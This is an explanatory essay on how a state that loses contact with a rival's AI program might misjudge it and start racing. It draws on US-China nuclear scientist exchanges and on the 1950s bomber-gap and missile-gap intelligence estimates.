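# Losing sight of a rival's AI program: intelligence estimates, worst-case planning and racing

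## What a state learns from contact with a rival, and what is left when contact ends

Rival states that develop a dangerous technology try to work out how far the other has got, because much of their own policy depends on it. In the Cold War this meant tracking bombers, missiles and nuclear warheads, and for the United States and China it now also means tracking artificial intelligence (AI). Visibility is what one state can reliably know about another's program. Some of it comes from cooperative access, which is what the rival permits through talks, visits, exchanges of researchers, inspection or testing of its AI models. The rest comes from espionage and from what the rival leaves in public view. A common fear is that a state that loses cooperative access will assume the worst and start racing, which means developing faster or with less caution because of what it believes the rival is doing.

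Suppose an American company tells the White House that its next training run, the months-long computation that creates a new AI model, may produce a system it cannot reliably control, and that six more months of safety work would help. Officials have to decide whether to delay the run without knowing how far behind the nearest Chinese developer is. A delay would matter little if the gap is two years. But if the gap is only two months, waiting could give the lead to a Chinese developer that may have done even less safety work.

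*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research institute, ran six times with players in roughly this position. The players, who were advising a president, first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach, within twelve months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most mental work. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had reached AGI itself. The players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted a government better able to check them. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself recommended speeding up American work or hampering China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with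 Beijing. The intelligence was invented, so the exercise is better evidence of how advisers reason than of what a president would do.

RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the United States and China to the players in the prisoner's dilemma, who must each decide whether to betray the other without being able to communicate. Real governments usually have some way to communicate. Contact between the two on AI was widening in late 2026. In September they held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for a channel for quickly warning each other of serious AI incidents and for talks on assessing advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A full loss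 of contact is therefore still hypothetical.

### What contact reveals, and how it misleads

One well-documented case of contact between two secretive programs is the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists, who visited each other's laboratories from the late 1970s until 1999. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed one of the American laboratories, Los Alamos, from 1986 to 1997, describes what the two sides learned. Hecker promoted the exchanges and regrets their end, so his account may favor them, but it includes several episodes that reflect badly on them.

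Much of what the Americans learned could not have been photographed. By 1994 they had concluded, from conversations with their Chinese counterparts, that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict procedures rather than design. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, which means that an accidental detonation of the explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. The visitors also learned that the director of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons laboratory, could personally approve foreign visits and collaborations, and that the academy seemed to regulate and inspect itself. When Harold Agnew, a former head of Los Alamos, toured the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982, Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links, the electronic codes that prevent an unauthorized detonation. The request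 suggested that they were already thinking about the risk of unauthorized use.

An exchange of AI researchers could similarly reveal which failures a laboratory worries about, who has the authority to stop a release, and which approaches it tried and dropped. The dropped approaches matter because researchers seldom publish them, though they often discuss them with colleagues.

Scientists can also mislead, intentionally or not. Reed, in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, recalls five visitors to a 1989 physics conference in Albuquerque who seemed to be cheerful academic tourists and turned out to be leading weapons scientists. Hecker gives a more troubling example. In October 1994 the hosts at the academy told the Los Alamos delegation that China needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. That same week the academy carried out a test at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge.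 According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose history Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would later let China put several on one missile. The safety explanation was not false, since China reported success with a safer explosive in a 1996 test, but it left out the work on new warheads, which an American planner would most have wanted to know about.

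Official and semi-official talks are better suited to learning what the other government wants, and occasionally why. After 1999 the Chinese general in charge of weapons research would resume laboratory contact only if Washington stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, explained to Hecker the reason for this demand, which looked like obstinacy from outside. He said that American accusations of theft had spread through the Chinese media, and that even relatives of China's weapons pioneers had come to believe the pioneers owed their success to spying. However, talks have rarely changed much. Hecker cites Brad Roberts's assessment of years of semi-official nuclear dialogue, which found that participants came to understand each other's doctrines, vocabulary and fears better, but that policy and mistrust stayed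 much the same. Delegates also speak under instructions, and a government can use them to pass on a reassuring story.

A state that can run its own tests relies less on anyone's word. At Lop Nur, Agnew picked up some cores of drilled rock and gave them to Los Alamos for analysis. The tremor from an underground explosion depends on the surrounding rock as well as on the bomb, so a seismologist abroad who does not know the rock can only roughly estimate the bomb's yield. Data that American visitors gathered on the geology and depth of the tunnels later made US estimates of Chinese yields more precise, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). A few days of access thus improved remote measurements for years. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for one country's evaluators to run the other's model before its release and look for failures that the developer had missed or played down.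 But the developer would choose which version to hand over and could keep back a stronger one. The results would also go out of date faster than those from Lop Nur, where the rock stays the same, because AI companies replace their models within months.

The host controls all such access. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, only two American nuclear weapons experts have officially visited Lop Nur. Danny Stillman, the laboratory's intelligence chief, learned more about China's weapons sites than any other American, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the Chinese welcomed this attention for reasons of their own. Hecker guesses that they wanted to see how Americans organized research, more than to collect particular secrets, and that they later rebuilt their academy along American lines. Letting a rival learn in this way is a real drawback of contact for a state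 that thinks itself ahead.

The exchanges collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs. Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes later revived, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed away. Hecker can still judge from open sources that China went on to build a strong weapons science program. He believes that the security improvements Americans helped bring to civilian sites also reached the weapons complex, but without direct contact he cannot be sure.

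### What remains without it

A government that has lost cooperative access can still use satellites, intercepted communications, human agents, trade records and published work, each useful for different things.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) points out that anyone can now commission commercial satellite images that resolve details of about 30 centimeters. Analysts search such images for signatures, the outwardly detectable traces of a hidden activity, such as the cooling equipment and power lines of an AI data center. These help analysts judge a site's size but reveal little about what its computers are doing. Customs data and company accounts can help analysts count the chips a country has bought, but they omit smuggled chips and don't show how buyers used the rest.

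Intercepted calls and messages reveal more about plans and opinions. Mulligan, a former CIA officer writing in the agency's own journal, expects them to become harder to trust, and imagines a state that hides its important phone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes. Human agents could help pick out the real ones, and can also report what leaders intend or what is stored on computers with no outside connection. But agents can also make things up, and language models make plausible inventions easier to produce. Mulligan also worries that an intelligence officer without training in AI may hear something important and fail to recognize it. The subjects such officers should know to listen for include the performance of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached), how well developers secure them, and whether anyone has lost control of one.

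A state can learn from a rival's published work without spying. Chinese and American developers publish technical papers, and some release models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model's numerical parameters and then run and test it. A foreign analyst can learn more from an hour with such a model than from many photographs of the building where it was trained. But the analyst learns only about the model the company chose to publish, not about its successor.

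### How analysts build an estimate

In the United States the formal product of this work is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question, with dissents noted. Sherman Kent, who helped create the practice at the CIA, explained its logic in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with the example of a briefer who makes three statements about a photographed airfield. The first, that the airfield is new and has a 10,000-foot runway, is as good as fact. The second, that it is almost certainly military, is a judgment from strong but circumstantial evidence, namely that every aircraft on it is military. The third, that its owners will probably lengthen the runway some day, has hardly any evidence behind it, and perhaps there can be none, because the owners may not have decided yet.

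Kent also pictured an estimate as a pyramid. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) reproduces a description of this pyramid, in which facts form the base, sound assumptions form the sides, and the most likely outcome is at the top. The fewer facts analysts have, the more the estimate depends on assumptions. When facts are scarce, the same facts can support several different conclusions.

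The size of an AI training run is roughly the number of chips, times the share of their full speed that the developer achieves, times the number of days. In an invented example, satellite images put a rival's chips between 40,000 and 80,000, and analysts can only assume a share between 20 and 50 percent and a run of 60 to 120 days. The smallest run that fits is 480,000 chip-days at full speed and the largest is 4.8 million, a tenfold range. A visiting researcher then learns that the share was 40 percent and the run took 90 days, which narrows the range to between 1.44 million and 2.88 million, a factor of two. If the visits stop and the rival starts a new run, the estimate for that run again spans a factor of ten.

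Losing the visits raised the top of the estimate and lowered the bottom, while the geometric midpoint fell slightly, from about 2 million to 1.5 million. Thinner evidence makes a state plan for a larger threat only if it decides to prepare for the top of the range. This is worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most dangerous rival program that the evidence does not rule out.

The wording of an estimate adds to its uncertainty. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor and was startled to hear that a senior State Department reader had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The vague wording left the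 State Department reader less alarmed than Kent had intended, so vagueness does not always increase alarm.

### Three unknowns and a chain of four links

A government facing the decision on the training run does not know how capable its rival is, what it intends or how careful it is. Capability is like Kent's military airfield, a matter of fact about which outsiders can gather evidence. Intention is more like the longer runway, since the rival's leaders may not have made up their minds. Carefulness means what a developer does to test, control and secure its models, as distinct from what it says. It is also a matter of fact, but it leaves few signs that outsiders can see, since a data center looks the same from above whether or not anyone inside tested the model. Carefulness is probably what a state loses sight of first when contact ends, as Hecker's uncertainty about China's weapons sites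 suggests. A state may also wrongly fill one gap with evidence about another, for instance by treating a large data center as proof of a plan to race, or secrecy as proof of recklessness.

The fear that lost contact leads to racing amounts to a causal chain with four links:

1. A state that loses contact with its rival has less visibility into the rival's program.
2. Because it sees less, it estimates the rival's capability or progress to be higher.
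3. Because of the higher estimate, it builds faster or takes less care.
4. The rival notices and speeds up in turn.

American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s are the usual evidence for this chain, and former officials who call for AI talks with China rely on a version of it. Any step in the chain can fail. Other sources may make up for the lost contact, analysts may respond to thin evidence by guessing low, and a government may lack the money or chips to build any faster.

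Some critics think that underestimating a rival is the greater danger. JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which showed that the gap between American and Chinese AI was much narrower than many had expected. The bank's analysts attribute the surprise partly to a belief in some American circles that China can imitate but not innovate. Hecker makes the same complaint about American views of China's nuclear program. If they are right, a state that knows little about a rival may assume that the rival is inferior as easily as it assumes the worst.

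Another objection is that knowing a rival's progress can speed up a race. A developer that believes it is far ahead thinks it has time to be careful. If it learns that a rival is level with it, it may start to cut corners, so better visibility would help only when the news is reassuring.

Others doubt that AI programs can disappear from view, because companies sell their models, publish papers and build data centers the size of factories. JPMorgan Chase's analysts argue instead that neither the governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so outsiders rarely see the true state of the competition until some event exposes it. DeepSeek's release fits both views, since observers had missed a good deal before January 2025 but found out because the company published the model.

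## The bomber gap, 1954 to 1958

In the mid-1950s many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. This supposed shortfall, known as the bomber gap, never existed. From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as aerial refueling tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

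The United States had never had contact with the Soviet bomber program. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA historical essay, describes Soviet bases, factories and weapons as almost invisible to foreigners except on occasions that the government controlled, such as the annual May Day parade. The bomber gap can therefore show whether analysts who see very little overestimate a rival's forces, but not what happens when contact ends.

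Two aircraft, the Bison and the Bear, caused the alarm. The Bison was a four-engine jet that looked comparable to the American B-52, and the Bear was a slower turboprop with a longer range. Both counted as heavy bombers, meaning they might strike the United States and return. The smaller Badger, a medium bomber, could reach most American targets only on a one-way flight.

### Ten aircraft over Moscow

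CIA's *May Day Parade* (1954) records that observers saw a single Bison at the 1954 parade. American analysts did not expect regular production to begin until the second half of 1955 and forecast 50 in service by mid-1957. Then, in April 1955, Western observers in Moscow saw as many as ten Bisons flying together in rehearsals for that year's parade.

National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council that month, gives the Air Force's reasoning. If ten Bisons could fly at once, at least 17 must exist, so production must have started in August 1954. The Air Force then projected that output would rise to 13 a month by the end of 1957.

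The better-known display came in July, at the Aviation Day air show. According to the CIA essay, apparently the same ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers concluded that at least 20 were in service. Because part of any fleet is always under repair, analysts estimated that the Soviets might have up to 40. The ten were apparently all the Bisons built by then. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) instead says that ten Bisons and Bears made six passes and observers counted 60 aircraft. The CIA version better fits the agreed estimate of March 1956, which put about 40 Bisons in operational units.

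| Step | After the April 1955 rehearsals | After the July 1955 air show |
|---|---|---|
| Bisons seen | 10 | 10, taken for at least 20 |
| Bisons thought to exist | At least 17 | Up to 40 |
| Production forecast | 13 a month by the end of 1957 | About 16 a month on average to mid-1959 |
| Force forecast | 247 built by the end of 1957 | 400 in service by mid-1959 |

The forecasts in the right-hand column come from the March 1956 estimate, which projected that the Soviets would build about 700 Bisons by mid-1959. The monthly rate follows from that total.

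Most of the growth in the forecast came from assumptions about production. Three months before the air show, the Air Force had already turned ten real aircraft into a forecast of 247. People usually tell this story as one of Soviet trickery, but the repeated passes at the show can explain only a doubling.

The forecast also became less accurate as the agencies gathered more evidence. In 1954, after seeing one Bison, they had projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. That estimate was close, since the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. A display arranged by the Soviet government later misled the analysts, who could not tell how much of the fleet it included. On May Day 1957 observers again counted ten Bisons, according to CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957), although about 40 were in service by then.

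### Why the forecasts stayed high

The agencies raised their bomber forecast during 1956 and repeated it in January 1957, in CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957). That May, an internal memorandum, CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), compared the forecast with the aircraft analysts could find. The agencies first cut the forecast in November, in CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), and cut it much more deeply in 1958.

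| Document | Heavy bombers in service | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-56, March 1956 | About 75 in January 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-4-56, 1956 | 90 Bisons and 130 Bears expected by mid-1957 | About 800 by mid-1960 |
| SNIE 11-6-57, January 1957 | About 75 in October 1956 | 800 by mid-1960 |
| Memorandum, 16 May 1957 | 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears | Doubts the 800 |
| NIE 11-4-57, November 1957 | 90 to 150 in mid-1957, with tankers | 400 to 600 by mid-1960, with tankers |
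| SNIE 11-7-58, 1958 | 100 to 125 in mid-1958, with tankers | 100 to 200 by mid-1960, with tankers |

(An SNIE is a special estimate, written outside the regular series.)

Between January and October 1956, the agencies did not change their estimate of how many bombers the Soviets had in service. They did not lower their forecast either, although Soviet factories would have had to work much faster to meet it. In January 1957 the agencies argued that 800 was within Soviet capacity if more plants switched to heavy bombers. In a dissent, the Army's intelligence chief calculated that going from 40 Bisons to 500 by mid-1960 would require more than ten a month. The evidence showed two or three a month, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. Analysts never confirmed a second Bison factory, and output at the one they knew, at Fili in Moscow, peaked at three or four a month in the summer of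 1957.

The forecasts also implied that output would climb steeply, as it often does when workers build the same aircraft many times. But Soviet engineers kept modifying the Bison until about mid-1956, so the factory's workers probably couldn't settle into a routine.

Most of the error probably came from what American analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted. The January 1957 estimate acknowledged that its evidence was incomplete and that it therefore relied partly on judgments about future Soviet requirements. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would consider a stronger ability to attack the United States essential and would put substantial effort into heavy bombers. They even took the development of the Bison and Bear as a sign that the Soviets intended to build a large force. In what intelligence officers call mirror-imaging, they expected the Soviets to follow a path similar to the American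 one, which had led from the B-29 to the giant B-36 and then to the B-52.

The Soviet air force had traditionally supported armies and prepared for war in Europe and Asia. For that it needed medium bombers, which the American estimates undercounted. In January 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet long-range force to have 700 Badger medium bombers in mid-1960. By November they had concluded that about 850 were already in service in mid-1957. The analysts had equally poor visibility of both kinds of aircraft, but they overestimated the bombers that most threatened their own country and underestimated the ones the Soviets were building in quantity.

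### Which service gained

The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet bomber numbers, since it was the best argument for buying more American bombers. It also had a large part in producing the estimate. According to a later CIA study, the armed services' intelligence branches were the main contributors to military National Intelligence Estimates from 1955 to 1961. Garthoff says the CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections.

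The figures soon reached Congress. In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, held three months of hearings on air power. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviets would be stronger from 1958 on and might then feel they should attack. According to Arms Control Wonk, the hearings concluded that the Soviets already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money.

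The dissents in the November 1957 estimate fit this pattern. The Air Force wanted to count all of the 400 to 600 aircraft as bombers and add 300 to 350 tankers, for a total of 700 to 950 in mid-1960. The intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Joint Staff objected that even the lower figures required a rise in production that nobody had seen. Naval intelligence favored the low end of the range through mid-1958. The Army and Navy had the better evidence, though their doubts may also have been self-interested, since they competed with the Air Force for money.

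Self-interest is only part of the explanation, since an Air Force that was inflating every threat would hardly have let the agencies undercount Badgers. Garthoff writes that the intelligence agencies had a broader habit of hedging toward the most plausible worst case, because an underestimate might bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. Policymakers should have decided whether to plan for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but analysts who hedged this way partly made that decision before the estimate reached the White House.

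### What the U-2 settled

The U-2, a high-flying spy plane, first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. By 10 July U-2 pilots had photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and none of them had any Bisons. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* presents this as the end of the dispute. It says the photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, and allowed the White House to refuse the extra B-52s that the Air Force had requested to catch up.

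The bomber gap probably did not end that quickly, because the agencies still forecast 800 heavy bombers six months after the flights and up to 600 after sixteen months. In CIA's *Current Interest in Heavy Bomber Production* (August 1957), an officer wrote that a cable from the agency's director indicated "a major concern" with the estimates of heavy bomber production.

One reason is that empty parking areas at nine bases reveal little about factories. Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* makes a similar point. In January 1957 the agencies listed about 27 home bases for Soviet long-range bombers and still believed that about 40 Bisons were in service, so the aircraft were presumably at bases the U-2 had not photographed. The agreed estimate had been about 40 since March 1956, before any U-2 had flown over the Soviet Union, and had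 never included the Air Force's figure of 100. The photographs helped refute the Air Force's claim about current numbers, but the agreed forecast for 1960 depended on what Soviet leaders would decide to build.

Secrecy also slowed the correction. The CIA allowed only a few people to see the U-2 photographs and considered them too sensitive to use in its publications, so many of its analysts worked without them. When the agency gave out lower Bison production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered the new ones to save money.

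The photographs may well have persuaded the few officials who saw them in 1956, but the written estimates came down more slowly. Garthoff credits detailed CIA work on Soviet aircraft factories, which drew on U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence, with bringing the forecast down by 1958.

### The correction that waited

By the spring of 1957 the CIA doubted the forecast. In March it had a memorandum titled CIA's *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957). On 16 May the Board of National Estimates, the senior CIA group responsible for NIEs, told the agency's deputy director for intelligence that the Soviets probably had between 65 and 85 heavy bombers in service. The agencies had projected 220 for mid-1957. The board agreed that this cast doubt on the figure of 800.

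Even so, the board advised against an immediate correction. It thought the agencies could probably agree at once on a current figure of fewer than 50 Bisons and fewer than 50 Bears. But what the Soviet force would become mattered more, and the board wanted several more months of evidence on that. There were inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last increasing. The board also doubted that it was wise to revise the bomber forecast separately from the submarine and missile forecasts, which normally appeared in the same annual estimate. Because the subject was "critical and contentious", it proposed to collect the armed services' contributions about a month early to leave more time to argue over them.

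These were reasonable grounds for delay, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that anyone was protecting a budget. But the agencies had moved faster when the news was bad. Less than three weeks after the April 1955 briefing, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955) moved the expected arrival of jet heavy bombers in the Soviet air force from late 1956 to 1955, which turned out to be right. The downward correction came six months after the board's memorandum, and 800 remained the agreed forecast until then.

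The agencies were still unsure in November. They had what they called unusually good evidence on the Bison factory, and it pointed to about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears in service. But they allowed for as many as 90 Bisons, which would have required a second factory, and they had almost no evidence of one. They also thought that if production really was low, the Soviets had most likely chosen a modest program. Yet even the low end of their forecast for mid-1960 would have required the Soviets to build almost nine heavy bombers a month.

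The 1958 estimate finally brought the bomber forecast into line with actual Soviet production. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for his father's White House, Eisenhower compared that year's annual estimate with the previous one and found them generally consistent except on long-range bombers. By then analysts believed that Bison production had virtually stopped and that the Soviets had probably also stopped building the Bear, at least for a time. They suggested that Soviet planners were disappointed with the Bison's range and increasingly confident that they would soon have intercontinental missiles.

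## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957, while American agencies were still arguing about bombers, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that no defense could stop in flight. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready to fire by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program that put speed ahead of cost. The United States planned to have only 65 by 1961. This expected shortfall became known as the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

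*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* brings together three accounts of the episode: an essay by Bird and Bird, a declassified history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 missiles was left over from the bomber gap. Air Force intelligence had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit what it assumed were their American targets. When the bombers did not appear, it applied the same number to missiles. The switch was less clear-cut than this suggests, since the agencies did not give up their high bomber forecast until 1958. But Kaplan is right that they had no solid evidence for 500 missiles.

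### What analysts could see

The Americans knew a good deal about the missile itself. A radar in Turkey tracked test flights, and other equipment intercepted the measurements that missiles radioed to the ground. A U-2 photographed the test site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, two days after the Soviet announcement. CIA scientists who had never seen a Soviet missile used this data to estimate its size, fuel load and accuracy. By 1959 outside experts had correctly concluded that the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead.

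Test flights reveal little about how many missiles a country is making or where it is putting them. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a 1960 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reported that an exhaustive review had failed to establish a production rate or identify any operational unit or launch site outside the test range.

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. According to the 1960 estimate, the claim seemed credible because the Soviets had been testing since 1957, most tests had succeeded, and the pace had picked up in early 1959. Analysts could not find the factories and were using what they knew about test flights to support Khrushchev's boast about production.

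### Twenty-five tests

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, thought there must have been more. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so six tests were too few to fit the forecast that the Soviets would soon field 100 missiles. Lanphier took the complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, and they took it to Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence. An interagency committee found no missing tests and suspected that Lanphier's Air Force sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that the count was inconsistent with the forecast, but it was the forecast that was wrong.

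Dulles and his staff came to share this view over the following months. In August 1959 Dulles called in a panel chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, which reviewed the evidence and questioned the committee that had assembled it (Hyland, Irvine and colleagues, 1959, *Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel on Status of the Soviet ICBM*). The panel included senior officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force missile programs, who knew from their own work how much testing a new missile needs.

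At its last meeting, in November 1958, the panel had expected the number of Soviet tests to rise from 10 to between 30 and 40 by July 1959. By late August it had reached only 25. A government rushing to field a new weapon would probably have tested it faster, so the panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate". In December 1957, by contrast, the agencies had thought the program might already be a crash effort. The panel now expected the Soviets to deploy only about ten missiles in the short term.

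This reasoning had weaknesses. A missile that works well needs fewer tests, and about 80 percent of the SS-6's flights succeeded. The panel still allowed for 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962, although the Soviets had only 38 launchers in the middle of that year. It also wrongly placed the first base at Polyarnyy Ural in northern Russia, where the Soviets abandoned construction during 1959. But the panel judged the pace of the Soviet program correctly a year before any satellite returned film, by comparing a count of tests with the number it had expected.

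The director passed the panel's findings to the president in *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower* to prepare him for talks with Khrushchev. The panel also recommended more aerial photography, according to Hyland (1959) in *Intelligence Panel Urges Expanded U-2 Reconnaissance to Locate Soviet Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*. Eisenhower had suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. He later allowed the flights to resume.

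In February 1960, the agencies issued their next forecast of Soviet forces, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964* (Office of the Historian). They adopted the panel's view of the pace and predicted that the Soviets would reach 500 missiles in mid-1963 or later. They also made launchers their main measure, since a missile in storage is no immediate threat, and expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961.

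Congress was suspicious of the lower figures. A year earlier the Secretary of Defense had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 a new secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap and that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the agencies had changed their method. Dulles replied that better evidence had given the CIA some grasp of Soviet decisions. After a difficult day of questioning, he ordered the agencies to review the evidence again.

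### One body of evidence, three forecasts

The review covered about 95 places where the Soviets might have put launchers. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites but handed over its supporting evidence only after a formal request from the review committee, which was chaired by an Air Force colonel. Apart from the test range at Tyuratam, the reviewers could not confirm any site and rated none as probable. They rated four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

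The United States lost its best source of photographs on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included suspected missile bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights ended. Three months later the intelligence agencies issued NIE 11-8-60, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. They admitted that they had too little direct evidence to establish the size of the Soviet missile program and had relied partly on general considerations, such as Soviet strategic thinking and the capabilities that Soviet planners might expect from a given number of missiles. The agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so they included three.

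| ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 35 | About 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | Between the other two | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | A few | About 50 | 200 |
| Agreed estimate, September 1961 | | 10 to 25 (September) | 75 to 125 |
| Actually deployed | 4 | 4 | 91 |

In mid-1961 the Soviet missile force was one-fiftieth the size the Air Force had predicted and less than a tenth the size the Army and Navy had predicted. The CIA's figure for mid-1961 comes from its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the numbers actually deployed come from Parkinson and Potter.

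The U-2 flights ended halfway between the February and August estimates, so comparing the two gives a rough test of what happens when a state loses visibility. The Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1961 from 185 launchers to 200. The CIA's figure of 150 was within the range that the agencies had agreed in February. The Army and Navy, which had accepted the low end of that range, 140, cut their forecast to about 50. The spread widened, but the forecasts did not all rise. The comparison does not isolate the effect of losing the flights, because the agencies had also just reviewed all their evidence, and Kaplan dates the Army's and Navy's low figures to February, before the flights ended.

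### Proving a negative

In a footnote to the August estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected to how his colleagues had treated the failure to find missile bases. He wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The other agencies had the reasonable answer that they had not looked everywhere.

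One clear photograph can show that a missile base exists, but analysts can rule out a large force only by seeing every place where a base could be. The SS-6's bulk narrowed the search, because the missile probably had to travel by rail, and each one needed enough propellant to fill at least five large tank cars. But the region best suited to the longer-range version stretched from Moscow to Lake Baikal, and analysts could rule out only the major cities within it.

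Analysts could also consider what building a large missile force would require. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile specialist, calculated from American experience that fielding 500 missiles on the predicted schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in the U-2's coverage could more easily explain why nobody had found the launchers than why nobody had found signs of such a large effort.

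The Air Force, by contrast, thought American coverage was so poor that a failure to find missiles counted for very little. In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the estimate issued that June, the Air Force's intelligence chief listed six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and about 20 more under consideration. He conceded that some might prove to be mistakes but said others would "undoubtedly" turn up to replace them. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, even gave briefings on Soviet missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Analysts who argue this way can explain away any empty site, although a fruitless search should count for less when it was unlikely to find something that was there.

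### Corona and Penkovsky

The CIA's Corona satellites took photographs from orbit and dropped the film back to earth. The program's fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, was its first successful photographic mission, and it brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, though, and provided no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. A second mission that December took the first satellite photographs of an ICBM site.

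On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam and a three-month halt in testing there. Over the next months they worked out that a new type of missile had exploded at launch, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The missile, later called the SS-7, was smaller than the SS-6 and used fuel that could stay in its tanks. Until then the strongest evidence for a large SS-6 force had been that the Soviets kept testing the SS-6. If they had a better missile coming, they had good reason to build few SS-6s.

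Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met his American and British handlers in April 1961. A CIA report of 16 May records his view that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM program that hardly existed yet. But he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy served such goals.

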